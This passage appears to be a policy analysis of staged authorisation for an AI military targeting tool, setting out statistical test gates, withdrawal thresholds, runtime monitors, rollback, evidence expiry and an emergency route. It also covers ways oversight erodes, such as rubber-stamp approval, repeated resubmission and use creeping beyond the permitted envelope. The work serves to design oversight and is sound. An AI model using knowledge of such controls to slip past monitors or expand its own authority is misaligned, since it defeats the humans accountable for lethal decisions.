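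| Checked advice | Recommend targets; staff check each one independently | The same brigade and conditions | No serious error in 299 shadow cases | Division commander, if the test agency agrees | Three or more serious errors in 100 checked outputs, or checkers who cannot keep up |
| Bounded use | Recommend up to 50 targets a day; analysts check a random sample | The same brigade and conditions | No serious error in 299 checked recommendations, and officers catch planted errors | Division commander, if the test agency agrees | Three or more serious errors in 100 checked outputs, or expired evidence |
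| Wider use | Recommend targets to more brigades | New conditions, added one at a time | No serious error in 299 cases in each new condition | Senior Pentagon official, advised by the operational test office | The bounded-use rules, applied to each condition |

The commander accepts the risk and the test agency can block the move, so nobody who wants the tool can promote it alone.

### From recorded data to wider use

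If the tool makes no errors in 299 replayed cases, that supports an error rate below 1 per cent, provided the cases are independent. Ten vehicles from one convoy, for example, would not count as ten independent cases. The tool also has to find enough targets, because it could avoid serious errors by recommending only a few obvious ones. Testers could require it to find at least as large a share of real targets as the brigade's staff find now.

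In shadow running, the headquarters feeds the tool live data but hides its output from the people who choose targets. *CHAP* lists agreement with human decisions as evidence for promotion, and agreement is easy to measure. But a tool and a staff that both relied on the military's old record would have agreed about the school in Minab and both been wrong. Analysts therefore have to check each recommendation against sources that neither used. At one case per analyst per day, this takes ten analysts six weeks. The army also has to decide in advance whether those analysts may pass on an urgent warning, such as an enemy column that nobody else has noticed. They probably should, but that case would then no longer count as part of the shadow run.

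At the checked-advice stage, the tool's advice needs two checks. Before a strike, staff quickly check it against a fresh image or a report that the tool did not use, to protect people on the ground. Afterwards, analysts check it more thoroughly to provide the evidence for moving the tool to the next stage.

This stage also tests whether officers catch the AI's errors. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes promoting an AI agent based partly on its correction rate, the share of its outputs that people had to correct. In a headquarters, a low rate could also mean that tired officers had stopped checking, so testers would still need to plant errors.

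In bounded use, officers review recommendations as usual, without the extra check on every one, and analysts thoroughly check a random 100 from each two-week batch. Wider use then adds brigades and conditions. Results from open country are weak evidence of how the system will perform in towns, so each new condition needs its own 299 cases.

Even a good tool could easily fail at least one of three gates that each require 299 cases without an error. A tool with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance of passing each gate, but only a 41 per cent chance of passing all three at the first attempt. If testers instead used 473 cases per gate and allowed one error, its chance of passing all three would rise to 77 per cent. They would have to check 58 per cent more cases, so an army short of analysts might reasonably prefer the shorter test and accept some failures by bad luck.

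### When should the army withdraw the tool?

Once the tool is in bounded use, it returns to checked advice if analysts find three or more serious errors in a batch of 100 checked outputs. A tool with a true error rate of 1 per cent would trigger this rule in 7.9 per cent of batches, and one with a rate of 5 per cent would trigger it in 88 per cent. Stricter and looser rules give different results:

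| Errors in 100 that trigger withdrawal | Chance at a true rate of 1% | Chance at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 88% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 56% |

Withdrawing the tool at the first error would fail most batches from a tool that just met the requirement, and the staff would soon look for ways around the rule. If the threshold were five errors, a tool whose error rate had risen fivefold would stay in use almost half the time. With a larger sample of 200 and withdrawal at five or more errors, false alarms fall to 5 per cent and detection rises to 97 per cent, but the same ten analysts need four weeks instead of two.

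Detection is slow in any case, because each batch takes two weeks. In that time, a tool with a 5 per cent error rate makes 35 wrong recommendations at 50 recommendations a day, or 140 at 200 a day. Officers would catch some of these, but the daily cap limits the harm more than refining the statistics would. Analysts can also stop as soon as they find a third error, which takes about 60 checks on average at a 5 per cent error rate. Stopping early saves time without causing extra false alarms, because a batch with three errors fails anyway.

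All these figures hold only if analysts recognise every error they check. If they catch only 70 per cent, a true error rate of 5 per cent looks like 3.5 per cent, and the chance of withdrawal falls from 88 to 68 per cent. An army that makes its checks less thorough to save time therefore weakens the rule, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

The rule would withdraw a tool with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent about twice a year. That is tolerable because the tool only drops to checked advice, so a false alarm takes up staff time, but officers still see the tool's recommendations. A tool with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would trigger the rule less than once in 6,000 batches.

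Some events should trigger demotion immediately, without waiting for a count. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, requires immediate demotion after a critical error or when there are too few people to check the output, and it lets any team member trigger the demotion without formal approval. Promotion remains slow and needs evidence. An army should suspend the targeting tool after one confirmed strike on a wrong target that the tool recommended, and keep it suspended until investigators know why it happened. A nervous lieutenant may sometimes suspend a useful tool by mistake, but this usually leads to only a few days of extra checking.

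### Monitors, rollback and expiry

A runtime monitor checks each case as it arrives, to try to prevent errors that sampling would reveal only afterward. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a design in which a decision module selects either the learned model or a less capable but more dependable alternative. The module might check whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the answer. For a targeting tool, the alternative would be staff using the ordinary procedure.

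Suppose 900 of every 1,000 recommendations fall inside the envelope, where 1 per cent are wrong, and 100 fall outside it, where 20 per cent are wrong. Without a monitor, 29 are wrong, or 2.9 per cent. A monitor that holds back 80 of the 100 outside cases leaves 13 wrong out of 920, or 1.4 per cent. That halves the error rate but still misses the requirement. Testers have to measure the monitor as well as the model. According to the guidebook, they must also check that switching is fast enough and that the person taking over is not too tired or inattentive to do so.

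Simple monitors may be the most valuable. For example, a monitor could block the tool from recommending a building as a target if its record is more than six months old, until someone adds a recent image. A block would be safer than a warning because officials can ignore warnings, as they reportedly did before the strike on Minab.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that updates pass an audit and then a limited trial, with a stated stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. It also warns that restoring the old configuration does not reverse effects outside the system. An army can't undo a strike, but it can withdraw recommendations still waiting on a target list. To do that, it needs a log of which version produced each recommendation and where staff copied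 it. The old version may also be out of date, because the enemy may have changed since the army last used it.

Evidence also needs an expiry date. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make each verification of an autonomous weapon or AI capability valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". A company that replaces its model every three months would release twelve models in that time, so it matters a great deal who decides whether a new model is similar enough. The bill would also require monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way people use the system, which could reveal problems sooner. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence law largely follows this bill. It is unclear whether the bill would cover a tool that only recommends targets,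 since it includes "artificial intelligence capabilities" but exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons.

For the targeting tool, 90 days would be a more sensible limit. The samples from bounded use would supply more than 600 checked recommendations in that time, so renewal would take little extra work as long as analysts kept checking. If they stopped, there would be no current evidence to support renewal, and the tool would automatically return to checked advice.

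Some changes should end the evidence early:

| What changes | Example | What the army does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer retrains it | Tests it under a change plan agreed in advance, or returns to replay |
| Data | A supplier updates the drone's camera software | Returns recommendations from that camera to shadow running |
| Mission | Commanders want to find missile launchers in towns | Starts at replay with new cases |
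| Enemy | Troops begin to use a new decoy | Returns to checked advice at once and collects examples |

*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would make such demotions automatic when results on repeated tests get worse, for example after a model upgrade. That works for changes that software can detect, but a person has to notice and report others, such as a new decoy.

Richard and colleagues propose assigning an owner to any uncertainty that testing cannot remove. In practice, a named officer would sign a short list of what is still unknown about the tool, such as how it behaves in smoke. The officer would need the power to suspend the tool. They would also need a duty to hand over the list when leaving the post, because the next commander would otherwise have permission to use the tool without knowing what is uncertain about it.

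### What a readiness scale adds

Defence programmes already grade new technology by Technology Readiness Level, from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operations). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that this scale is misleading for AI. A model can reach level 7 (prototype demonstrated in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

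The targeting tool, for example, could qualify for level 7 during shadow running and level 9 after a few successful missions with checked advice. It would then have the top grade before bounded use began, and nothing in the scale would lower that grade when the enemy changed its camouflage.

Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose five criteria that an AI system must meet separately:

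| Criterion | What it would mean for the targeting tool | When the army could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | It respects rules of engagement and no-strike lists | Replay, with forbidden targets included |
| Justified confidence | Tests in varied conditions support its error rate | Replay and shadow running |
| Governance | Someone tracks versions and can switch it off | Before checked advice |
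| Data readiness | Its data cover the terrain, weather and vehicles it will meet | Before replay |
| Human readiness | Officers know its limits and when to overrule it | Checked advice |

The criteria act as gates, so a high score for data cannot make up for untrained officers. Browne and Bailey also point out that people can become fully ready only if they can practise on the real system or a very good simulator, which is an argument for a stage like checked advice.

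The framework's weakness is that it sets no pass marks. For example, it would hold back a language model that invents facts in 10 per cent of trials, but it leaves decision-makers to settle what rate would be acceptable. Panels of experts would judge alignment until better methods exist, and two panels might disagree. The five criteria are a good list of what a decision to promote the tool should cover, but they need numbers like the ones above before anyone could use them to block a promotion.

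### What transfers from medicine and driving

Drug companies usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then hundreds or thousands, and they keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. In many large trials, an independent committee can recommend stopping under rules set before the results come in. Armies could similarly introduce an AI system to progressively larger groups of users, set stopping rules in advance, and have an independent committee recommend when to stop.

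Militaries can't copy the rest of the drug-trial model so easily. Apart from the problem of consent, a drug stays the same from the first phase to the last, whereas a developer may replace a targeting model twice in that time. And while a disease may become resistant to a drug, an adversary can deliberately study how a system is tested to find out how to defeat it.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies staged authority to AI that assists doctors. The AI begins by comparing the output of a fixed set of rules with the patient's situation, and gains a more active role only as evidence accumulates. Even in the last stage, the AI is not fully autonomous and has only defined uses under supervision. The same limits apply to wider use of the targeting tool.

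Medical regulators handle frequent updates more directly. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker of an AI medical device agree future changes with the agency in advance. According to Vecchione's summary, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended modifications, how the maker will develop and validate them, and their possible effects. The maker can then release covered updates without a new application for each, although some changes still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

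The targeting tool needs something similar, because shadow running and checked advice together take about three months. If the developer replaced the model every three months and each version started again, each would be replaced about when it reached bounded use. A change plan could cover retraining on new images of the same vehicles from the same sensors. Testers would replay fresh hidden cases, then run the old and new versions side by side on live data. If the two agreed on 950 of 1,000 inputs, ten analysts could check the 50 disagreements in a working week. Any error in the other 950 would be one the old version also made, and the regular samples have already put an upper limit on how common those errors are.

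The plan would not cover a new type of target, a new data source or more authority. Changes that an enemy forces on a developer are the hardest to describe in advance, so the plan would help more with routine updates than in a crisis. Device makers also answer to an outside regulator, so the Pentagon would need test agencies independent enough to refuse approval.

Operating envelopes work less well in war than for automated cars. An enemy who learns that the tool works only by day in open country will move at night through towns. The army would therefore have to keep the envelope secret, and should still expect the tool to become less useful as the enemy works out its limits.

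A self-driving car that leaves its permitted conditions can often stop at the roadside. A headquarters would have to go back to choosing targets without the AI tool, which works only if it still has people who know how. If it keeps only about 20 people for targeting, as the XVIII Airborne Corps did in its exercises with Maven, it can hardly switch the tool off, and the rules for withdrawing it become harder to enforce. A brigade could guard against this by working without the tool for a day or two each month.

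### Would the stages survive a war?

A commander under attack may be unwilling to wait for 299 cases to be tested. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports a concern that the department will get "bogged down in process" while developing such systems. Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argue in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. Both are former directors of the operational test office, so they might be expected to favor testing, and they give no figures. They want front-line units to try small updates alongside proven systems, in a "controlled and reversible way", rather than wait for a perfect product.

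Checking every recommendation is also more practical than it sounds. The campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. If a quick check takes an hour, 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts could check them all. War on the Rocks reports a claim from Project Maven of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would take 625 analysts at the same rate. An army without that many analysts would have to slow down or check less. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. This weakens the assumption that slowing down would have lost anything important, though speed could still have been valuable, since strategy can fail for other reasons.

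Staging is too slow to complete during a short war. A tool that entered shadow running on the first day of the 38-day campaign would still have been in shadow running at the end. Most of the work therefore has to happen in exercises before a war, and those exercises may not resemble the war closely.

Stages can also turn into formalities. Browne and Bailey admit that governance can become box-checking, and a gate with a delivery date attached is especially easy to approve without scrutiny. One safeguard is to record every failed attempt. A tool with a 1 per cent error rate has only a 5 per cent chance of passing a 299-case gate that allows no errors, but if the developer may submit it unchanged ten times, its chance of passing at least once is 40 per cent. An unusually high pass rate can also reveal a problem. Ten tools that each had an error rate of 0.1 per cent would have only a 5 per cent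 chance of all passing, so ten passes in a row would suggest that the tools were better than that or that the testers were missing errors.

Use of a tool can spread beyond its envelope even if nobody changes a rule. An officer who trusts the tool with tanks may try it on buildings because the software allows it. Developers can block requests outside the envelope, and the army can count them. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) lists attempts to bypass policy among the evidence for deciding whether to promote an AI tool in computer security. Many blocked requests may mean the envelope is too narrow to be useful, in which case testers should gather evidence for a wider one.

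A less visible kind of creep happens when officers approve recommendations without reading them. Richard and colleagues observe that when people approve almost all of a system's recommendations, the system has in effect taken over the decision. If officers in the checked advice stage approve 99 per cent of recommendations within seconds, the tool already has the authority of a later stage without having qualified for it. The test agency should therefore check how officers use the tool as well as which stage it is officially in.

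Rare errors are the hardest problem because small stages can't find them reliably. Passing three gates without a serious error would cover 897 cases. If the tool and conditions stayed the same throughout, that would rule out an error rate above about 0.33 per cent, which could still mean up to 43 serious errors in 13,000 recommendations. Small stages can limit how many people a newly discovered fault harms, and wider use can then supply enough cases to detect rarer errors. If ten brigades each checked 100 outputs a month and shared their results, they would reach 3,000 in three months, enough to rule out an error rate above 0.1 per cent if they found no errors. A fault in a database that all ten use could still affect all of them at once.

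### An emergency route

An army will sometimes decide that it cannot wait, and people are more likely to ignore a plan entirely if it has no emergency route. Officials can already waive the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and the Coons–Reed bill would also let an official "temporarily waive" an updated legal review during a conflict "for longer than one year". Read literally, this wording sets a minimum length for the waiver but no maximum, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

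A better emergency route would let a commander skip shadow running and go straight to checked advice for 30 days, limited to one type of target, one area and ten recommendations a day. The replay stage could stay, because a computer can finish it overnight if testers have prepared the recordings. Staff would still check each recommendation before a strike, and the tool would log all of them, including those officers rejected. Anyone on the staff could still suspend the tool.

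After 30 days, the software would stop making recommendations unless a more senior commander had read the log and renewed the permission. The log would by then hold up to 300 recommendations, and ten analysts could have checked them all by each reviewing one a day. Those checks would provide roughly the evidence that the commander skipped. If the analysts had not done them, the senior commander would have no basis for renewal, and the tool should go back to shadow running. Browne and Bailey would also allow a system with a known shortfall into service in an urgent case, provided that its users know about the shortfall and have a plan to reduce the risk.
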